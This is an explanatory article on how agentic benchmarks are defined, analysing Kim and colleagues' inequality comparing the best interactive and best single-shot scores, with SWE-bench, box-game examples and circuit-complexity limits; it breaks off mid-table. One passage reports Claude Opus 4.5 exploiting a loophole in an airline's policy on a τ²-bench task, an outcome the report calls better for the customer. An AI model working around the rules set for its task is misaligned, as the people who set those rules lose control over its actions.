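# Defining Agentic Tasks by the Advantage of Interaction, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

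## Agents, benchmarks and single answers

An agentic benchmark is a standardised test of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system completes tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, running programs and changing files, and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Older AI tests mostly consist of questions whose answers are graded. Researchers do not fully agree on what makes a test "agentic", and a test can provide tools that make little difference to the result.

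In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues study when several AI agents working together outperform one. They first had to separate tasks that call for interaction from those that do not, and they proposed classifying tasks by how much interaction raises the best achievable success. They credit the groundwork to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025), in which Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use such benchmarks. But that paper is mostly about whether the tasks and scoring are sound enough to make the results trustworthy.

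### A question answered at once

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Each problem, with its inputs and its criterion for success, is a task instance. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has multiple-choice questions at roughly undergraduate level, in subjects from chemistry to law. An easy question of this type would be "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", followed by four options. A grading program compares the system's letter with the correct letter, and the score is the percentage of instances the system gets right. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU by early 2026, according to the same report.

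A score is somewhat less reliable than it looks, because the same system can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, therefore distinguishes a task from a trial, which is one attempt at the task. A system might succeed in 90% of trials on one task and 50% on another, so evaluators run several trials and average the results.

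Most of these systems are built around a language model, a neural network whose numerical settings developers adjust on very large amounts of text until it predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Answering "B" to the question about the atmosphere can take a single forward pass, while a paragraph of explanation takes a hundred or more.

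Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written-out reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. The additional forward passes produced a better answer using only the riddle and what the model had retained from training.

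### A bug repaired step by step

A language model has to act to learn the contents of a file it has never had as input, because thinking alone won't reveal them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, say that a language model acts as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. It acts through tools, such as a web search or a file editor, which are programs it can run by writing a command in an agreed form. The environment is whatever those commands act on, such as a folder of code, a website or an airline's booking database. The feedback from a command is called an observation. Software known as a scaffold or harness carries out each command and adds the observation to the model's next input. A benchmark score for "an agent" therefore always measures a model and a scaffold together.

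A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt. Kim and colleagues give an example that begins with the agent searching for "pandas", a Python software library, and the environment returning "Found 5 files". A policy is the rule that determines the next action from the history so far. In these systems the language model supplies the rule, but it does not always receive the full history. For example, the scaffold that Yang and colleagues built shortens every observation older than the last five to a single line, so that outdated material doesn't fill the model's input.

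*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can repair faults in real software. It contains 2,294 repairs drawn from the public records of twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each instance gives the system a report of the problem, averaging 195 words, and a snapshot of the project's code, averaging about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human programmers who originally fixed these problems changed, on average, 33 lines in one or two files. The system has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, about 120 in the average instance. At least one of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, and most of the others check that nothing else has broken. The instance counts as resolved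 only if the patch applies and all the tests pass.

An agent using the scaffold of Yang and colleagues usually has to find the relevant code first. It can search the project for a file name or a phrase from the report. If a search has more than 50 hits, the tool shows none of them and suggests a narrower query, so the agent's next action depends on how common the phrase is. Opening a file displays at most 100 lines at a time. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the agent has opened a 3,093-line file from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, and the displayed lines include a branch that handles equations of degree above three. The model then writes that the code needs to check that all the powers are the same, and issues a command to replace lines 404 to 407. It could give those line numbers because the viewer had just displayed them. If the new text contains a syntax error, the editor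 discards the change and returns the error so the agent can try again. The agent can also run the program or its tests and revise the patch if something fails.

Agentic tasks are harder to score correctly than multiple-choice questions because an agent's closing message is unreliable evidence of what it did. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and received, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

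### When does a test measure interaction?

The general-knowledge item and the bug repair do not divide neatly into two kinds of test, as the history of SWE-bench shows. Jimenez and colleagues ran their first experiments on it without any interaction. A retrieval program ranked the project's files by how well their words matched the problem report, the experimenters pasted the top files into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Later agents worked with the same reports, code and grading tests, and differed only in how they attempted the task.

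Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call the two styles of testing response-centred and interactive evaluation. They defend response-centred tests, often called static benchmarks, for many purposes because every system receives the same inputs, the results are easy to compare, and the test is easy to repeat. These tests work as long as the question contains most of the evidence that a grader or a system needs and nothing the system does early on changes what it faces later. They work badly when a click on a web page can close off an option, a command can change a stored record, or an early mistake can be corrected later. In such cases, much of the evidence about the system's ability comes from the trajectory.

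Xuan and colleagues reject several outward signs of interaction as unreliable. A ten-turn conversation is not interactive in their sense if its author fixed all ten prompts in advance, because the system's replies cannot affect what comes next. Written-out reasoning of any length does not qualify either, because nothing outside the model responds to it. A tool call is not enough if it only performs a hidden calculation without changing the environment or the evidence used for grading. A short task with a single tool call can qualify if the result changes what the system has to deal with next.

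Kim and colleagues class GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems in mathematics, as static, but they point out that one could present it as agentic by supplying a calculator. The record of an attempt would then contain an action, an observation and a further action based on it, as the record of a bug repair does. But current models can solve these problems without the calculator, and removing it would make little difference. A bug repair in which the agent must find the fault, and learn from a failed test that its first idea was wrong, appears to measure something more.

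An agent working on SWE-bench might not need to discover anything. The benchmark draws on public code, so a model may have seen the project, or even the repair, during training. Bengio and colleagues call it data contamination when developers train models on the questions that evaluators later use to test them. If a model can recall the repair, it doesn't need to search the files, and the instance tests memory however long the trajectory is. Kim and colleagues accept that improvements in ability could have a similar effect, so a task such as SWE-bench that needs interaction today may later be solved with a single answer.

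Whether a task is agentic depends on what interaction contributes, which cannot be determined from the test's format. Kim and colleagues compare the best success that any interactive policy could reach with the best that any single answer could reach. Other authors define agentic tasks differently.

### Why the classification matters

People read scores on agentic benchmarks as evidence of what a system can do when it acts in the world. Companies already use agents for software engineering, research and customer service, and static tests are less useful for choosing among them once the leading models all score above 90%. Attention has shifted to tests like SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with manually vetted tests, where language models went from 40% to more than 80% in a year, according to Anthropic's guide. A buyer or regulator who sees that rise will probably conclude that agents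 have become much better at navigating unfamiliar code, which is justified only to the extent that success on the test depended on that skill.

Some failures occur only when a system acts. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which an ordinary pop-up advertisement derailed an agent's whole task. Even a perfect score on a knowledge test would give no warning of this. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an account of the research for general readers, Kim and Liu (2026) add that a single error in a long series of steps can spread through all the later ones. Bengio and colleagues also describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which systems do better in controlled tests than in actual use. Mistaking a static test for an interactive one can only widen this gap. Conversely, someone who judges a system solely by its single answers may underrate what it could do with a few tools and the chance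 to check its work.

The label also affects engineering decisions, which is why Kim and colleagues defined it. They argue that much of the evidence for teams of agents outperforming single agents came from static benchmarks. Several copies of a model can answer the same question and vote, which tends to remove stray errors. Voting works poorly when each agent is changing things, because after a few steps the agents may no longer be working from the same facts. An engineer who relied on the static results could pay for five agents and get worse work than one agent would have done.

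Official guidance on testing treats agentic evaluations as a separate category. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excludes them from its scope. It notes that many of its practices also apply to them, but that they raise further issues, including the reliability of the agent, the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works). Whether a test counts as agentic therefore helps determine which precautions apply to its results. Those precautions are still being developed. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

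Even a test that clearly requires interaction can score an agent wrongly. Anthropic's guide describes an attempt by its model Claude Opus 4.5 at a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, although the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in Anthropic's judgement, reached a better result for the customer than the test's designers intended.

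## The definition as an inequality

Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when "optimal performance substantially benefits from adaptive interaction". To make this precise, write A for the best score that any interactive policy could reach:

$$A = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

Write B for the best score that any single answer could reach:

$$B = \max_{g} \mathbb{E}[R(g(x))]$$

The definition then requires that

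$$\frac{A - B}{A} > \delta$$

The numerator is the score that interaction adds. Dividing it by the interactive score makes the left-hand side the relative advantage of interaction, which is the share of the best achievable score that a system loses if it has to answer at once. If this share exceeds the threshold δ (delta), the task counts as agentic.

### Reading the symbols

Here x is a task instance, such as one problem report with its snapshot of code. An interactive policy π (pi) produces the trajectory τ (tau) of one attempt. In this study, every action is a tool call. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, has only two tools, one for running a command and one for submitting the answer.

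The single-shot function, g, receives x and returns a final answer with no observation in between. Kim and colleagues call it a "single-forward-pass function", which for a language model would literally mean generating one token. How much computation g should have is debatable.

R measures success, often as 1 for a solved instance and 0 for a failure, though a grader can also give partial credit. The formula applies R to both a trajectory and a single answer, so the comparison is fair only if the grader holds both to the same standard. This is easy for a software repair, where both produce a patch and the same tests run on it. It takes more care when the task is to move a meeting in a calendar, because someone has to carry out the single answer, which might be a list of commands the system wrote in one go, before the grader can inspect the changed calendar.

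The symbol 𝔼 is an expectation, the average score over many attempts. Kim and colleagues take it over task instances and over chance events in the environment, such as a simulated customer who words a request differently each time. Because the average covers many instances, "agentic" describes a set of problems, not any single one. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark contain everything needed to answer them, and the other half cannot be answered without a search. An ideal agent scores 1, the best single-shot function scores 0.5, and the relative advantage is 0.5, although no individual question has that value.

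Language models also choose their tokens partly at random, and the definition's expectation leaves this randomness out. The omission doesn't affect the algebra, because a policy that picks at random among several rules gets the average of their scores and so can't beat the best of them.

### Why the best of each kind

"Max" means the highest value over all policies, or over all single-shot functions, which is why the definition says "optimal". The comparison is meant to describe the task. If it used a particular agent and a particular single answer, the result would also depend on how well the agent was built. An agent that wastes steps, or loses early observations when its history exceeds the model's input limit, might do worse than a single answer even on a task where a competent agent would gain a great deal from interaction.

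The drawback is that nobody can observe a maximum. An experiment gives the scores of existing systems, and better systems may be possible with or without interaction. A weak agent makes the measured advantage too small, while a weak single-shot system makes it too large. Suppose the best possible scores are 0.9 with interaction and 0.45 without, a relative advantage of 0.5. Experimenters with a mediocre agent that scores 0.6 would calculate 0.25. With an excellent agent that scores 0.9 and a careless single-shot prompt that scores 0.18, they would calculate 0.8. A measured value is therefore not a lower or upper bound on the true one unless the experimenters can show that one of the two scores is the best possible.

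### A prize in one of n boxes

In a small example, a prize lies in one of n closed boxes, chosen at random with equal chances. The system must name the right box. The task description gives the number of boxes but no clue about where the prize is.

An interactive agent may look before it answers. It opens boxes until it finds the prize, names that box and scores 1 every time. A single-shot function has to name a box from the description alone, and whichever one it names has a 1/n chance of being right. The relative advantage is therefore

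(1 − 1/n) / 1 = 1 − 1/n,

which is 0.5 for two boxes, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. A more capable model would not change these figures, because no amount of reasoning about the description reveals where the prize is. In this respect the boxes differ from a school mathematics problem with an optional calculator.

Interaction helps here only because the prize is placed at random and the description does not reveal its location. If the prize were always in box 3, the function that returns "3" would score 1 and the relative advantage would be zero. A newcomer would still have to open boxes to find the prize, but the definition compares interaction with the best single-shot function, which would be the one that returns "3".

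Limiting the number of looks brings out what the division does. Suppose the agent may open only k boxes, with k smaller than n. It finds the prize with probability k/n. If it doesn't, it guesses among the n − k boxes that remain, which adds another 1/n to its chance of success:

best interactive score = k/n + ((n − k)/n) × (1/(n − k)) = (k + 1)/n.

The best single answer still scores 1/n, so the relative advantage is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1), which does not depend on n. With one look, it is 0.5 for any number of boxes. For two boxes, that look raises the score from 0.5 to 1. For a hundred boxes, it raises the score from 0.01 to 0.02, which few people would call a substantial benefit. The inequality treats both cases alike because it depends only on the ratio of the interactive score to the single-shot score, which is 2 in each case.

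### The range of possible values

The relative advantage, (A − B)/A, equals 1 − B/A. It lies between 0 and 1 under two assumptions, one for each bound.

The lower limit holds if an interactive policy can ignore its observations and return g's answer. The best policy then scores at least as much as the best single-shot function, so A − B is never negative. This requires that the agent can submit that answer through its tools, as it can on Terminal-Bench. Real agents can score below B because they fall short of the best policy. If an agent scores 0.4 where the same model's single answer scores 0.5, the measured value is −0.25, and the experimenter can conclude that the agent is poor.

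The value of 1 − B/A cannot exceed 1 if rewards are never negative, because B is then at least 0. It is exactly 1 when a single answer never succeeds and interaction sometimes does. If the scorer deducts marks, the value can exceed 1. Suppose naming the right one of four boxes scores 1 and naming a wrong one scores −1. The single answer then averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, the agent still scores 1, and the formula gives 1.5.

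If nothing succeeds, A is zero and the value is undefined. This would happen with an impossible task or a grader that rejects every answer. A similar problem arises in measurement when a benchmark is so hard that every existing system fails. A better agent might later show that interaction helps a lot, but the current scores give no evidence either way.

For positive scores and a threshold below 1, the inequality can be written as B < (1 − δ) × A. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the best single answer must score below 80% of the best interactive score. In the original box game, the task is agentic when n is greater than 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.5, the game needs at least three boxes, because two boxes make the sides equal and the inequality is strict.

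Mathematicians had studied a closely related quantity, the "adaptivity gap", for two decades. According to *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026), Dean, Goemans and Vondrák formalised it for a packing problem in which the items have uncertain sizes. An adaptive policy chooses each item after seeing how the earlier ones turned out, while a non-adaptive policy makes all its choices in advance. The gap is the worst-case ratio of the best adaptive value to the best non-adaptive value. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out that the gap is never below 1, because non-adaptive policies are a special case of adaptive ones. For the same reason, the relative advantage is never below zero.

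For a single task with ratio r = A/B, the relative advantage is 1 − 1/r, so results about one quantity translate into the other. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* proves a gap of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for a family of selection problems in which each further item tends to add less than the one before. This corresponds to a relative advantage of at most 1/e, or about 0.37, on the scale of Kim and colleagues. Observing results along the way helps in these problems, but the best fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of the best value. The box game has no such limit, since its ratio is n. The translation is imperfect because a non-adaptive policy in this literature may carry out a long series of choices fixed in advance, which is more than giving a single final answer. The gap also describes the worst case, while Kim and colleagues average over instances.

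### What the definition was for

Kim and colleagues wanted to compare teams of agents with single agents on benchmarks where interaction matters, and they use the definition to justify their selection. They wanted to move away from static tests such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which a team of five agents had reached 89%. They describe two conditions for the selection: language models do poorly when they must answer in one shot, and progress takes several steps in the environment.

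They then compared five designs. In the single-agent design, one model works through the task in a single loop and keeps one history. The other four use several agents:

- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs together without checking them against each other.
- In the centralised design, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task to other agents and combines what they return.
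- Decentralised agents debate with one another over several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

The experimenters gave every design the same tools, the same task prompts and a matched budget of tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial, so a team of three shared roughly as many tokens as a lone agent could use. Without that control, a team might do better simply by using more computation. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small, cheap ones to the companies' stronger models of 2025.

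A configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. The first version of the paper, in December 2025, had 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The 2026 version added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which brought the total to 260. The table gives success rates averaged across models.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Problems used | Mean success, one agent | Best team design and its mean |
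|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combines information from several web pages | 100 | 0.318 | Decentralised, 0.347 |
| Finance-Agent | Analyses company earnings and market trends | 50 | 0.349 | Centralised, 0.631 |
| PlanCraft | Crafts items in the game Minecraft | 100 | 0.568 | Hybrid, 0.346 |
| WorkBench | Handles e-mail, calendars and other office work | 100 | 0.629 | Decentralised, 0.664 |
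| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | 20 | 0.522 | Hybrid, 0.511 |
| Terminal-Bench | Performs system administration and other command-line tasks | 20 | 0.344 | Independent, 0.350 |

Teams helped most on the finance questions, which split into parts such as revenue, costs and market comparisons. They did badly on PlanCraft, where each move changes what the agent has available for the next. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 80.8% on the finance questions, dividing the improvement by the single agent's score. Under the definition of an agentic task, the divisor is the higher score, which would make the same improvement about 45%. Neither figure is a relative advantage of interaction, because the single agent interacts too.

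The analysis does not use the inequality after the benchmarks are chosen. The researchers predicted how well a configuration would do with a statistical model whose inputs include the general ability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents and the success rate of a single agent, but not δ or the relative advantage. A reader who rejects the definition can therefore still accept the findings about teams, at least for these six benchmarks, but has less reason to believe that they describe agentic tasks in general. Kim and colleagues describe their contribution as the controlled comparison, and say that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench already had the properties they were looking for.

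Kim and colleagues left the inequality out of their January 2026 post on Google's research site. They wrote that agentic tasks "require three specific properties": sustained interaction with an environment, gathering of information that is not all visible, and a strategy that changes with feedback. The paper's introduction has almost the same list. The formal definition, which was already in the December version, is instead based on how much interaction improves the best score, so it can classify a task differently.

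For example, a task might hide a prize in one of twenty boxes, with a 95% chance that it is in box 1. An agent may have to open many boxes, and what it finds determines what it does next. This task arguably fits the description in the post, but answering "box 1" without opening any boxes scores 0.95. The relative advantage of interaction is therefore 0.05, so the task counts as agentic only if the threshold is below 0.05.

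### No threshold and no single-shot scores

Applying the inequality to a real benchmark requires values for A, B and δ. The 2026 paper reports how well many interactive systems did, and these results are relevant to A. Kim and colleagues say only that the threshold δ depends on the task. They give no value for any of the six benchmarks and no procedure for choosing one.

The paper also has no table of single-shot scores on the six benchmarks, only the statement that base models perform poorly in that mode. It does list each model's results on question-and-answer tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but those tests contain different problems, so their results cannot be used as B. The single-agent column cannot be used as B either, despite the similar name.

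Whether SWE-bench Verified counts as agentic depends on the missing single-shot score. The best single agent in the study, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 80% of the 20 problems. If 0.8 were the best that any policy could do, a single-shot score of 0.1 would give a relative advantage of 0.875, and a score of 0.4 would give 0.5. Someone might describe either single-shot score as poor, but with a threshold of 0.6, the benchmark would be agentic only in the first case. The agent's own score is also uncertain, because with only 20 problems its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 95%.

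The gap is more worrying for PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues describe an efficient attempt in which the agent looks up the recipe for a diorite wall, moves six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. They call a separate inventory check redundant because every agent can see the inventory. A model that remembered the recipe from training might be able to write down the remaining moves at once. A single-shot run on the same 100 problems, graded by carrying out the moves, would largely settle whether many PlanCraft problems are like this.

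The study sets one numerical condition, that trajectories on each benchmark should be longer than three steps. The diorite attempt takes three turns, so this condition does not seem to hold for every efficient solution. Trajectory length would also be a weak substitute for the missing scores. If the prize is always in box 3, an agent that opens ninety-nine boxes before naming box 3 has a long trajectory but does no better than one that names box 3 immediately.

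## Which single answer is the comparison?

Running the missing single-shot experiment requires deciding what a system may do before it answers. Kim and colleagues allow "any single-forward-pass function", which literally means one run of a neural network. But "any function" could also cover every possible mapping from questions to answers, and the paper's examples suggest a model that reasons at length and then replies once. The same task can count as agentic under one of these readings but not another.

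### A table of correct answers

On the widest reading, g is a rule that gives one answer for each description, whether or not anyone could work that answer out. Most benchmarks then show no advantage of interaction, by the following argument.

1. Each description x fixes a correct answer, meaning that for each x there is some answer to which the grader always gives full marks.
2. A table that lists every description next to such an answer is a function from descriptions to answers, so g may be this table.
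3. The table scores 1 on every instance, so the best single-shot score, B, is 1.
4. The best interactive score, A, is at least B and cannot exceed full marks. So A is also 1, and the relative advantage is (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

The argument doesn't account for how hard the answers are to find. In SWE-bench, the original programmers' patch passes all the tests. A function that returns the right patch for every problem report and its code exists, because the benchmark's files contain both the inputs and the patches. So B = 1, even if every real agent needs dozens of steps to find a repair. The same reasoning applies to a web-research question with one reference answer, but not to a question about today's share price, because the same words have different correct answers on different days.

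The game with a prize in one of n boxes escapes for the same reason as the share price. Step 1 fails, because the description "four boxes" goes with box 1 in some games and box 3 in others, and a function can give only one answer per description. When every answer scores either 0 or 1, the best unrestricted function gives the likeliest answer to each description:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y \Pr(y \text{ is correct} \mid x)\right]$$

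For n boxes this is 1/n. The relative advantage therefore measures only the uncertainty that the description leaves open and interaction can resolve. This quantity is coherent and does not depend on any model, but it puts SWE-bench in the same category as school arithmetic. It is also sensitive to small design choices. If a benchmark designer places the prizes once, stores the positions and numbers the games, then the description "Game 17" determines which box holds the prize, and the table again gives the right answer every time.

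Requiring a "single forward pass" does little to rule out the table when the list of problems is fixed. A shallow network can easily store a table, because it can compare the input with every stored description at the same time and output the matching answer. This takes only a few layers, however many entries there are. A language model would need many passes to print a stored patch, but it would not need to reason between them.

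### Agentic for which models?

Kim and colleagues clearly mean something narrower than a maximum over all functions, because they treat "agentic" as relative to current models, with GSM8K and SWE-bench as their examples. A maximum over all functions doesn't depend on which models exist. The table of correct patches was already one of those functions before any model could repair software, so a new model cannot raise B.

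Their remark makes sense only if g ranges over a smaller set, such as the single-shot functions that models available at time t can carry out. The policies need the same restriction. With B_t and A_t for the best scores within these sets, the quantity becomes

$$1 - \frac{B_t}{A_t}$$

The published formula contains no such restriction, and the paper does not say which functions belong to the set.

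The label can now change in either direction as models improve, though the paper's two examples might suggest that tasks only lose it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If agents score 0.5 on a task and single answers score 0.1, the relative advantage is 0.8 and the task is agentic. If better models later raise these scores to 0.9 and 0.6, the relative advantage falls to 0.33 and the task loses the label. On another task, agents might start at 0.2 and single answers at 0.15, for a relative advantage of 0.25. If agents then learn to use the tools well and reach 0.8 while single answers only reach 0.2, the relative advantage rises to 0.75 and the task becomes agentic.

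Some evidence supports the direction predicted in the paper. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, reports that agentic runs helped most where single answers were close to chance. Where they were already moderately good, the gains were less consistent and many agentic runs did worse. These results compare different models and tasks, though, and do not follow one task over time.

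By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks in a common format, treats the label as a property of the benchmark itself. It uses three categories. Designers of agentic benchmarks assume that the system will interact with an environment, while designers of non-agentic ones expect an answer from the prompt alone. "Modified-agentic" benchmarks began as non-agentic, but giving an agent access to files and repeated runs measurably changes the results. The first two categories depend only on the designers' intentions, but the third also depends on the model, because someone has to run one to find out whether access changes the results.

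### What one forward pass can do

The narrowest class takes "single forward pass" literally. The output is one token, so the system can choose among options but cannot write a patch. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each option in one pass. To include coding environments, it had to present patches, search terms and tool arguments as ready-made choices. This makes SWE-bench a different task, because something other than the model has already produced the candidate repairs.

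One pass also limits how much a system can work out. Almost all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer text adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same.

This matters for a puzzle that lists many rearrangements of five cups, such as "swap the first and third cups", and asks for the final order. A person would work down the list, tracking the current order. A transformer that answers at once has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of parallel rounds. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task of this kind. Those that had to answer at once mostly got about 20%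 right, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Those that wrote out the intermediate orders solved it. To check whether the intermediate orders were simply better training material, the researchers also trained models to predict them without reading their own predictions back, which helped much less.

Theorists make the limit precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest route from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. A transformer that answers at once, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what intermediate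 tokens add for a slightly idealised transformer. It can follow any process with a finite set of states, such as the cups, if the number of tokens is proportional to n. If the number of tokens grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof by Li and colleagues, each token the model writes records the output of one gate in a deep circuit. The model then reads that token as input, so it can use the network's full depth again to compute the next gate.

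A very short chain adds little computational power. If each token is 0 or 1 and the input has 1,024 symbols, a chain of ten tokens can take only 1,024 forms, and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this argument to prove that computation with chains whose length grows only as the logarithm of the input length stays within constant circuit depth.

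Many of these limits rest on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The limits also concern inputs that keep growing. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, notes that the theory describes how the required reasoning grows with size, not what a given model can do at size 36. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), letting the number of layers grow even slightly with the input probably takes transformers beyond TC⁰, whereas extra width would have to be impractically large to do the same.

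B is an average over instances, so a task doesn't meet the definition of agentic just because a one-pass function fails on some inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach, which is B with g restricted to such circuits. For a cup puzzle with 60 possible results, the paper puts the ceiling at the guessing rate, 1/60, once the list of rearrangements is long enough. The lookup table does not help, because a list of 32 rearrangements can take about 10⁵⁷ forms, far too many to store. In the paper's experiments, four-layer transformers that wrote out the running result were right at every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased it.

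The restriction can sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. These models had learned to rely on written reasoning, so a model trained to answer at once might do better. The loss also varies with the kind of problem. Across 87 tasks that mostly ask for a judgement on a given text, Chen and colleagues found that the best one-pass model got 73.0% right and the best reasoning model 81.1%.

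A single pass is therefore a poor baseline for interaction. In the system that Kim and colleagues describe, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses each action. If g gets one pass, the policy has two advantages over it, observation and reasoning. On the long cup puzzle, an agent that reasons scores 1 and the best one-pass function scores 1/60, so the relative advantage is about 0.98, even though the description contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. Forbidding the agent to reason between actions would not solve the problem, because the agent could save a note with one command and open it with the next, reading back its own output much as a model does with written reasoning.

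### Replies with and without reasoning

A somewhat wider class lets the model give a complete reply, such as a number or a patch, but no written reasoning, which many people would call a single-shot answer. This restriction is hard to enforce because models sometimes reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore used two baselines for 29 open models. One was a prompt for the final answer only. The other supplied the opening of the answer and, on most of the tests, stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. Spontaneous reasoning affects which models appear to gain most from a chain of thought. A 16-token limit would be too short for a patch, and a longer limit leaves room for reasoning in the code comments.

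This class also misclassifies GSM8K, a set of school math problems that is the paper's standard example of a static benchmark. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K with intermediate steps and 5.2% after training to answer without them. If a policy may write out steps and g may not, the relative advantage is at least (20.6 − 5.2)/20.6, or about 0.75, when both use that model. GSM8K would then have counted as agentic at any threshold below 0.75, even without tools. Kim and colleagues give GSM8K as an example of "single-shot inference" and call it "direct chain-of-thought math". A single shot therefore includes reasoning at that point in the paper, although "single forward pass" suggests that it doesn't.

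The next class therefore lets the model read the description, reason for as long as its budget permits, and answer once. The model can now solve the cup puzzle, but it still finds the prize only once in n games. The amount of reasoning matters because, as *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows, one long chain of thought can do as well as exponentially many short ones on some problems. With a tight limit on g, some of the value of thinking would again count as value of interaction.

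B also depends on what the description contains, so two researchers could use the same class of g and still get different values. If the description includes a project's entire code, a model with an unlimited budget could in principle trace the program by hand and predict the result of every test. Running the tests would save it work but reveal no new facts. If the description is only the problem report, the files are hidden, and reasoning can't recover what the model doesn't already know about them. A typical SWE-bench project is longer than many models can take in at once, so an experimenter may have to leave most of it out.

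### Many attempts, fixed plans and fixed pipelines

Some evaluators let a model produce many answers and count the task as solved if any of them is right. This breaks the comparison because the grader selects the answer. With four boxes, four different answers always include the correct one, so "single-shot" success is 1 even though the model has no information about where the prize is. An engineer who runs the tests on each of fifty patches and keeps one that passes has likewise used feedback from the environment. A majority vote among the fifty uses only the task description, so it still counts as a single answer.

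For tasks that end in a changed environment, such as a rearranged calendar, the natural single answer is an open-loop plan, a list of actions that the system fixes in advance and carries out without using what it observes. Such plans are close to the non-adaptive policies in work on adaptivity gaps. The plan can include any action available to the agent, and the same grader can inspect the result.

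On a command line, one action can be a program. A model could write a script that opens boxes until it finds the prize and then names that box. The model gets no feedback while the script runs, but the script checks each box before deciding whether to open another, and it scores 1. A script that tries a second patch if the first one fails its tests is interactive in the same way. An open-loop plan therefore has to exclude commands that use the output of earlier steps to choose the next step or fill in the answer. Otherwise g can contain an interactive policy written as a program.

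A fixed pipeline allows more, because later steps may use the results of earlier ones, though its designer sets the order of the steps beforehand. The first SWE-bench experiments, with their separate retrieval step, used such a pipeline. As He and colleagues prove, a pipeline with a constant number of stages, each a single pass or another shallow computation, stays below the ceiling, so chaining a few such calls does not solve the cup puzzle. That limit no longer applies if the stages may reason at length. If the pipeline may also open all the boxes before it answers, it scores 1 and the box game has no advantage of interaction, because the agent has to look into the boxes but never needs to use what it has seen to decide where to look next.

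The table compares the classes on a four-box game with no limit on looking and a long cup puzzle with 60 possible results. An interactive agent that can reason scores 1 on both.

| What g may be | Four boxes | Long cup puzzle | What separates it from the agent |
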